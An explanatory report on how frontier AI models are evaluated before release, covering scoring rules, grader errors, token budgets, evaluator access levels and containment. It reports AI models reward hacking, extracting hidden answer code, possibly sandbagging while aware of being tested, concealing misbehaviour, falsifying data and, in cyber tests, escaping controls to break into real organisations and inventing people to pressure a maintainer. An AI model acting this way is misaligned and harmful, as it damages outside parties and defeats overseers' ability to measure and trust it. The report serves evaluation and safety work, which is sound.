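In capability tests, the definition of success also has to say whether cheating counts. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, as OpenAI describes it, the model's successes at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of them came from reward hacking, which means getting credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring without doing the work. When METR counted only the successes without reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The model and the tasks were the same, so anyone who quotes either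 figure needs to know which scoring rule produced it.

The rule mattered even more when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any public model METR had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's usual practice of counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving out attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

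Each rule can be defended. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure can underestimate its ability. Leaving out those attempts avoids this problem, but in METR's case it left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheats as successes measures how good the model is at beating the test. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

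METR also thinks that the wording of the task and the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats. So two teams that want to compare results should share their instructions word for word. Both sets of figures come from METR's tests in the first half of 2026. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

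A capability test can also understate what a model can do. If the model's safeguards make it refuse some tasks, the report should give the number of refusals. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is harder to spot. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for it by letting the model understand that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. According to OpenAI, the model still answered nearly everything correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was in an alignment test, compared with none of the controls. The scores are reassuring, but a model that recognizes a test for sandbagging may behave differently when it doesn't recognize one.

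### Who decides

Human graders are slow and programs make mistakes, so most large tests use both. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people then review each flagged run. This works well if the initial search misses few cases of cheating.

AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The monitor found cheating in 67 of GPT-5.4's 475 runs, or 14.1%, and in between 7.8% and 12.6% of the runs of four other models. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

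A plan should state how the team will measure its automated grader's errors. Usually, people grade a random sample of attempts without seeing the grader's results. The sample must include attempts that the grader counted as failures, or the team won't learn how many successes the grader misses.

### The budget and the stopping rule

OpenAI treats the token budget as part of the result, partly because AISI saw gains of up to 59% on its cyber ranges with ten times as many tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was also still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. Testers should report a score at that limit as a minimum.

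Testers used to have good reason to keep token budgets small, because older models soon got stuck and mostly wasted extra tokens. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, this began to change with models released around November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a test with a small budget can also hide progress from one model to the next.

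AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI warns that its samples were too small to give precise success rates. It was also unsure whether the effect extended beyond cybersecurity, since some of METR's results suggested that it might not hold for all software tasks. The Decoder reports that AISI later found the effect in other domains.

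At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60, but the total cost adds up because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each. METR, for example, runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In theory these take a day, but an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because of broken infrastructure and faulty tasks. A team with only a week of access should plan a smaller test.

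Irregular proposes another way to choose the budget, based on cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed). With a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget that gives the lowest cost per success is a sensible limit for each attempt. This measure also shows why a low success rate may not be reassuring. At $10 a run, a model that succeeds 5% of the time costs $200 per success, which many criminals can afford.

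The team also has to decide when the whole test ends. It can stop at the first successful attack if it only wants to know whether anyone can get through, but doing so inflates the success rate. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a team always stops after its first success, the rate it reports will average about 4.7%, because early successes produce very high figures. A lab that keeps testing until it gets a run of failures long enough to publish will report a rate that is too low. Fixing the number of attempts or hours in advance prevents both errors.

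### Zero in 300 against 12 in 200

The two teams from the start of this section can now try to compare their results. Suppose people read every transcript from the lab's test and confirmed that all 300 attempts failed. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/300, so the 95% upper bound on the lab's success rate is about 1%. For any long run of failures, this upper bound is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

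Even a 1% success rate per attempt can be unsafe, because attackers can try more than once. If the true rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The outside team's 12 successes in 200 attempts give a rate of 6%, with a 95% interval from about 3.5% to 10.2%. All of that lies above the lab's upper bound, so luck alone is a poor explanation for the difference. The grader is a better one. Suppose the outside team relied on a program that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. If the true success rate is r, the program will flag a share of 0.90r + 0.05(1 − r). Setting this equal to 0.06 and solving for r gives

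r = (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.012, or about 1.2%.

About ten of the twelve successes were probably false alarms. When nearly all attacks fail, even a small share of failures mislabeled as successes can outnumber the real successes.

The corrected rate is still slightly above the lab's upper bound, but it is very uncertain. Correcting both ends of the outside team's interval in the same way gives a range from zero to about 6%, so the two results no longer clearly conflict. Even this range assumes that the team knows its grading program's error rates exactly. If the team had checked the program on only 100 known failures and found five false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 11%. At 2%, the corrected success rate would be about 4.5%. At 11%, the formula gives a negative number, so false alarms alone could account for all twelve apparent successes. The team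 would learn more from reading the twelve transcripts than from any formula, and reading a random sample of the other 188 would show whether the program had missed any successes.

The 63% figure is calculated as if every try had the same chance of success, whatever happened before. But real attackers notice which wording got a partial answer and build on it, so their fiftieth try may be much more likely to succeed than their first. Once they find a method that works, they can reuse it, and their success rate may jump from 1% to nearly 100%.

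Assuming that attempts are independent can also overstate an attacker's chances. A 1% average success rate could mean that one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do. An attacker who wants one particular answer then has a 1% chance of getting it, even after 100 tries. METR found a milder version of this pattern in its capability tests. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

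The lab's upper bound also depends on the attempts being independent. If its 300 attempts were really 30 ideas, each tried ten times in slightly different words, the lab may have little more than 30 separate observations. The upper bound would then be nearly 10% instead of 1%. A report should therefore give the number of testers, requests and distinct methods along with the number of attempts.

The report should also give the hours of work, because attempts vary widely in effort. A script can make 300 attempts in a few minutes by shuffling words, while an expert might spend a day preparing one. Readers can also use the hours to calculate a rough upper bound on how often testers succeed. In Anthropic's latest bounty, testers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours. If the chance of finding one is the same in every hour, dividing three by 1,736 gives an upper bound of about one per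 580 hours. That assumption is doubtful, since testers learn as they go, and the bound applies only to people like those who took part. The report should therefore also describe who did the work and what tools they used.

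## Deciding what testers may see and for how long

The ten testers in the hypothetical plan have a paid account and a release candidate with its filters on. They can use these to show that an attack works, but not to learn what the model could do without the filters or whether the lab's own team has already got further than they have. For that, they need access that ordinary customers don't get.

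*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and time for testing. A lab can give testers a lot of one and little of another, so a reader learns very little from the phrase "pre-release access".

### What a lab can lend

Through the public interface, testers face the same refusals, filters and rate limits as customers, and the rate limits may prevent them from making enough attempts to get a reliable figure. If the lab turns the filters off, testers can see how well the model's refusal training holds up on its own. A helpful-only model has neither the filters nor the refusal training.

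Testers with fine-tuning access can train the model further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that earlier training suppressed. The deepest access is to the model's internals, which lets testers read its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and its gradients, which show how small changes to the weights or the input would alter the result. Testers can do this through an interface to the lab's servers, without taking a copy of the weights.

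Testers often need two versions of a model at once. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave CAISI one checkpoint representative of the launch version and another with reduced refusals for cyber tasks. CAISI's experts used the first and switched to the second when the first refused a request. This is an efficient way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show how much of that a customer could get it to do.

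Background information from the company helps testers interpret a model's behavior. If they have the system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives its model, they may be able to tell whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it was following an instruction. A list of training topics can help them decide which abilities to look for. The company's own test results can show an outside team where the team's methods fell short, and full transcripts can show whether the company tested the model only with its safeguards on.

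Charnock and colleagues point out that extra documents are of little use to testers who have no time to read them. They write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed.

### The access levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match each to a standard in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

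| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to checkpoints and a helpful-only version, with reasoning traces and the option to turn filters off | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities of those words, and the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fully customised fine-tuning and direct access to the filters |
| Information | Training topics, system prompt, the lab's statements about its own tests, and how the safeguards work and perform | Tool settings and a detailed account of the lab's test methods | Contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and staff access rules |
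| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in capability | A release decision that depends on the result |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" methods |

At AL1, a team can show that a jailbreak exists, or that the model can do a dangerous task when no safeguard stops it. One confirmed success is enough for either conclusion. If the team finds nothing, it can conclude only that the obvious attacks fail.

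With AL2, a team can better estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities, because it can fine-tune the model and see whether a missing ability appears. It can also see the filters' responses, so it can tell whether a filter blocked an answer or the model refused, which academic groups often can't do. With AL3, a team can look inside the model for signs of deliberate underperformance and check the lab's claims against the lab's full reports. If the team still found nothing, that would be much stronger evidence that the model is safe, though not proof.

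Charnock and colleagues call AL1 "black-box model access and minimal information", but it requires more than the name suggests. It includes information about the design and performance of the safeguards, and its minimum of 20 business days is the same as AL2's. A lab that gives testers a helpful-only model for a week therefore doesn't reach AL1.

The Code is voluntary. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show this another way. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with the European Commission to begin enforcing them a year later.

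According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the Code must have qualified independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk. A company is exempt if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe or can't secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. Companies must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources such as computing and engineering support. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues sometimes treat this as a requirement, but the word "appropriate" leaves companies some room to argue for less time.

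Charnock and colleagues' claim that AL1 meets the Code's minimum is open to doubt. The Code includes activations and gradients among its examples of adequate access, and AL1 provides neither. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also states that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This suggests that a highly capable model needs AL2. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

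Signatories also may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs to a model, or its outputs, without the evaluators' express permission. This keeps a lab from training its filters on the test requests. The usual solution is zero data retention, a setting under which the lab keeps no record of the exchange. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic uses it for external evaluations, and that OpenAI offers it on request before release if technically feasible. Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai replied that they neither log nor keep evaluators' inputs and outputs, although Google's testers share some by agreement so that the company can assess and fix problems.

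Zero data retention conflicts with another precaution, monitoring what models do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now monitors all work in which Astra, its most capable released model, uses tools, including evaluations. OpenAI introduced strict controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face. If the monitoring extends to outside testers, a company bound by the Code would need their permission first.

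### Is access to inputs and outputs enough?

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit needs more than the ability to send prompts and read answers. Casper also co-wrote the paper on access levels, which builds on that argument.

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so their results depend heavily on which techniques they use. Prompting has also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. A team that doesn't know the trigger could send a million prompts without finding it. Without information from inside the company, outsiders also struggle to check its claims about its model.

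Even modest extra access can save a great deal of work. Suppose a short forbidden answer consists of three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, each calculated from the text before it. The probability of the whole answer is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

A team that can see these probabilities gets the figure from a single run, while a team that sees only the answers would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing this one at least once. However, the figure covers only that exact wording. If the model reasons before it answers, the figure also depends on that reasoning, so the team would still have to sample different reasoning traces.

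The argument against deeper access is that it exposes more information that could be stolen or misused. A skilled person may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from those same probabilities. Someone with activations and gradients might reconstruct some of the model, and leaked notes on how to get past a filter would help attackers directly. Evaluators who work with several labs could also unintentionally carry trade secrets between them. Deeper access also takes up staff time, because people at the lab have to set it up, supervise it and answer questions, often just before a launch.

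Charnock and colleagues reply that labs can keep the weights on their own servers, use temporary accounts and appoint one person to deal with the evaluators. They consider AL2 clearly feasible today. Their reply is convincing for much of AL2, since a lab could describe its test methods in writing with little effort and reveal little. The reply is harder to assess for AL3, because the evidence that looking inside a model uncovers more comes from openly available models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model.

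Labs have mostly gone no further than the kinds of model access in AL1. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the deepest access they had given any outside evaluator. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai named a helpful-only or base model without filters, while Google DeepMind named Gemini 2.5 Pro with its filters off. The survey covered models from 2025. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, which goes well beyond what those companies reported.

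The access a team needs depends on the conclusion it wants to draw. The UK AI Security Institute needed only a way to send prompts and software to do it well to show that GPT-5.5 had a universal jailbreak. A team needs to see much more than a model's answers to show that the model isn't hiding anything.

### What reasoning traces add

For example, Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. In one task, Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50%, but it got 99.6% of the answers right. On two other sets of questions, it got everything right, with or without a reason to do badly. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that didn't sandbag on any of these tasks.

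The reasoning traces made this less reassuring. On the task where the model scored 99.6%, 52% of samples showed signs that it recognized an alignment test, and in some traces it even identified the task as a test of sandbagging or deception. The model may therefore have answered honestly because it recognized the test.

The published figures allow a rough check of that explanation. The model gave wrong answers in 0.4% of samples. Even if all the wrong answers came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the error rate in that group would be 0.4/48, or less than 1%. So the model also almost always answered correctly when its trace showed little or no suspicion.

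Traces don't settle the matter, because a model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always appear in them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, concludes that the model can often tell a test from real use without mentioning it. Traces can also be hard to read. OpenAI found that, late in one training run, a model's reasoning about how its developers would judge it had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to say whether it thought it was in an alignment test.

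Only some outside teams see the traces. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that METR and Apollo had used them in evaluations of its models since GPT-5. That summer, METR also had them for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Apollo didn't, so when Apollo tested Astra a few weeks later, it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of the older GPT-5.5.

Reasoning traces may also become less useful. OpenAI asked its models to reason under odd restrictions, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI also found that Astra tends to write shorter traces that contain less evidence of misbehaviour. If models can control their traces this well, outside teams have a stronger case for asking to see activations too, although researchers have not yet shown that activations are a reliable substitute.

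### How long testers have had

Labs don't always disclose how long outside teams had with a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the available figures up to April 2026 from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some details may be wrong. Most rows in the table come from that list. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 are from Charnock and colleagues, those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are from the Future of Life Institute, and the one for GPT-6 Astra is from OpenAI's system card.

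| Release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | External evaluators | 1 week |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Unnamed | Between 3 and 5 weeks at most |
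| Grok 4, 2025 | Unnamed | More than 5 weeks at most |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
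| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days, 2 of them with reasoning traces |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini probably agree, since 15 working days make three weeks. METR received GPT-5 four weeks (20 business days) before its release, but METR's evaluation took only three of those weeks. xAI's figure for Grok 4 is the longest. If it is correct, it contradicts the impression of Charnock and colleagues that no company had given evaluators more than 20 business days, but xAI didn't name its evaluators, so nobody can ask them to confirm it.

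All the 2026 figures in the table are well below 20 business days. This doesn't prove testing times are shrinking, because the testers differ from row to row and many releases have no published figure. A team with ready-made tests may need less time for a minor update, but neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor GPT-6 Astra was a minor update, and for each, at least one expert team had only three days to test.

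### How limited access weakens a conclusion

Apollo had too little time with Claude Opus 4.6 to reach any conclusion. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, for a launch on 5 February. According to a comment by Ivanov in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo said it couldn't assess the model's alignment properly, partly because the model was strongly aware of being tested. Apollo expected the further experiments it needed to take significant time. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists its assessments, records that it declined to give a formal assessment of this model. Declining was more useful to readers than a weak "no problems found", which many would have taken as approval.

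Apollo did publish results for Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at Astra's second-highest reported reasoning setting, 41.1% of samples showed signs that it knew it was in a test. Given this and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

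Findings from an early checkpoint may not apply to the released model, because the lab may change the behaviour that testers measured. In May 2025, Apollo reported more strategic deception in an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 than in any other frontier model it had studied. This was a serious warning for Anthropic, but customers couldn't tell from it how the released model would behave. Longer testing can make the problem worse, since a model may change a good deal in 20 business days. A sensible compromise would be to let testers build their tests on an early checkpoint and rerun the most important ones on the final version.

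Sometimes a conclusion depends on the company's word. After the UK AI Security Institute found the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't verify this. The institute's work therefore supports only the finding that an earlier configuration failed. OpenAI's statement may well be true, and the company says that its own external red-teaming campaigns confirmed it.

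Evaluators can prevent misunderstandings by stating what they didn't test. In a 2026 report on pre-release OpenAI models, SecureBio noted that the models regularly steered risky biology questions towards safer answers. But it hadn't systematically tested their resistance to jailbreaks, so it said it was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards.

METR goes further and tells readers which of its conclusions rest on material from the lab. For GPT-5, it obtained a formal statement from OpenAI that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol begins by listing what OpenAI provided: the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, raw reasoning traces, a guide to the Codex harness and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text.

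Such disclosure lets readers see where the reasoning could fail. METR's tests and OpenAI's incident reports showed that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, often quite openly. METR found this partly reassuring, because a company that notices and reports such behaviour would probably notice something worse. METR also credited OpenAI with extensively monitoring its internal use of the model and with not training the model against its reasoning traces, since such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR can't confirm either practice just by querying the model.

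METR itself points out that, by this argument, a later model that misbehaved much less might be better aligned or might have learned to avoid detection. It considers it impossible to tell which explanation is right through ordinary pre-release testing, because doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

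## Keeping the model and the test contained

The more access an outside team has, the more it could leak. In February 2023 Meta sent its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A newer danger is that a model escapes during testing. In 2026, models under test reached the open internet and broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Preventing leaks and preventing escapes require different precautions, so a partnership has to plan for both.

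### What could leak

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe the LLaMA leak and sort such dangers into a table called the Access–Risk Matrix. They drew on the views of 39 experts and wrote the paper for a taskforce run with Google's support by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

The matrix has a row for each of eight kinds of access, from sending prompts to using the computers that run the model, and a column for each of eight risks. An outsider might steal a working copy of the model, learn enough to build a similar one, tamper with the model, get past its safeguards, or use its abilities to do harm. The other three risks are accidental exposure of sensitive material, theft of a tester's login, and access that stays open after the test has ended.

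Hurel and colleagues rate a risk as high when access is the main route to the harm, medium when it helps, and low when it contributes only indirectly. A high rating therefore doesn't mean the harm is likely. For testers who only send prompts, they rate only the risk of jailbreaks as high. For test results, they rate the risk of accidental exposure as high, which matters to red teams because their notes may list every attack that worked.

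A lab that lets a specialist evaluator fine-tune an unreleased model is giving write access to the model's internals, which Hurel and colleagues consider the riskiest kind of access. They rate its risk as high for tampering, jailbreaks, harmful use and access that outlasts the test. They rate the risk of model theft as only medium, compared with high for permission to read the weights, presumably because a team can fine-tune a model on the lab's servers without being able to copy it.

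The next table applies the taskforce's recommended measures to this case. Hurel and colleagues don't estimate how much the measures would burden testers, so the last column is a rough judgment.

| Risk | Rating | Recommended measures | Likely cost to the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | High | Fine-tuning inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), a time limit, and agreed rules on disclosure | Fewer methods to try and less time to repeat a failed run |
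| Harmful use | High | Vetting of testers, and a deadline in hours for telling the lab about dangerous abilities | A later start, and reports on findings the team has barely checked |
| Access that outlasts the test | High | Logins that expire automatically, and a checklist for ending access | No way back to the model if someone disputes a result |
| Theft of the model | Medium | An environment that lets no data out, logged sessions, staff screening, and destruction of data afterwards | No use of the team's own analysis tools, and less evidence to keep |
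| Accidental exposure | Medium | Secure storage, security training, and a duty to report incidents | Slower work among colleagues |
| Stolen login | Medium | Hardware keys, and a check of the tester's security before access begins | Money and staff time that a small group may not have |

The taskforce's list of measures doesn't cover tampering, which is one of the risks rated high in this case. A lab can deal with most of that risk by letting the evaluator train a separate copy of the model that no customer will use.

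Session logs help a lab spot theft, but they are harder for evaluators to accept because they also reveal the evaluator's methods. Labs that have signed the EU's Code of Practice need the evaluator's permission to keep them. Destroying all the data would be a mistake, because an evaluator without transcripts can't defend a finding that the lab disputes. Both sides could agree to leave a sealed copy with a third party.

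Hurel and colleagues' matrix makes the developer responsible for every technical measure and leaves none to the tester alone. That works when the model and the test both run on the lab's servers, but in many cyber evaluations the tester builds the environment in which the model acts. The matrix also deals mainly with what people might do and largely leaves out models that misbehave on their own, which became the more urgent problem two months after the taskforce published it.

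### Irregular's test environment

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's cyber evaluations, when models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July 2026, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Anthropic found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and all took place in, or in contact with, an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI labs.

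In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the model did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompt also didn't limit where the model could look.

The fictional company in one test had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into others at the company. In the last case, a research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the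 target was real.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of this at the time, and neither did the first two victims Anthropic reached. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its search began. On 27 July it told Irregular and began notifying the three organisations. It was still trying to reach one of them when it published.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) complained that nothing suggested the company's own systems would have caught them. The complaint seems fair, because Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards for most evaluations. If six runs in 141,006 go wrong, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 4% chance of including any of them.

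In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident that the full search had missed. It occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the same evaluation partner. Anthropic staff came across the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which is to investigate all four incidents independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

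The assessment also corrected Anthropic's first explanation, given in July, which described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the target was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. A containment plan therefore shouldn't depend on the model recognizing that its target is real.

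Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the tester's side. Its engineers normally check that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company, but the domain was obscure and they missed it. Labs usually want results from thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. Monitoring is difficult because a model in a hacking test is supposed to look like an attacker, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in.

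These are good reasons why nobody spotted the attacks in the logs, but they don't excuse the open connection, which a simple check before the first run should have revealed. Irregular stressed to the press that this was no "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), but that is true only because there was no barrier for the models to get past.

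Other labs had used the same environment. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name and had used credentials it found to operate the site. The press reported Meta's case in early August. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed sources who said the Muse Spark 1.1 model had changed a company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that Irregular also listed Google as a customer, and Google confirmed a case in September.

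Irregular says it made sure the affected parties were told. But The Record reported that the company declined to tell it whether the problem had affected other clients, and that the company's later account gave no total. A tester with several clients may be the only one who knows that they share a fault, so the duty to warn them can't rest with any single lab.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

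AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 evaluation in which seven models attacked simulated networks in 122 runs. AISI ran the environment itself and deliberately left internet access on so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the models' full ability.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

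Some of the faults were in the instructions. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several they couldn't, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task falsely appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed.

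AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI then notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to warn the users involved. It also contacted other affected parties. OpenAI heard about its model's part on 3 August.

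Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose two actions came from the same run. These rates are uncertain, partly because the numbers are small. Separate runs can also influence each other when agents have open internet access. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Such influence undermines the statistics as well as the containment.

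Lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler warned clients against conflating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosures, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). The warning makes sense because the remedies differ. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier before they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI needed a stronger one. At Irregular, everyone assumed a barrier was in place when it was missing, and someone needed to check for it. AISI had chosen not to use a barrier, and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

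### What the labs changed

Anthropic kept external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models on hold while it wrote new rules for outside testers, and had resumed the evaluations by the end of August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the rules, which cover testers who work on unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

By default, the test must run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. The tester must then confirm that the model can solve the task. This check addresses one of AISI's problems.

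Every prompt should state which targets, actions and networks are allowed. It should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is no internet access. If that claim is false, as it was at Irregular, the model has a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise, but an instruction not to use the internet still applies. Some evidence suggests that clearer limits help. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

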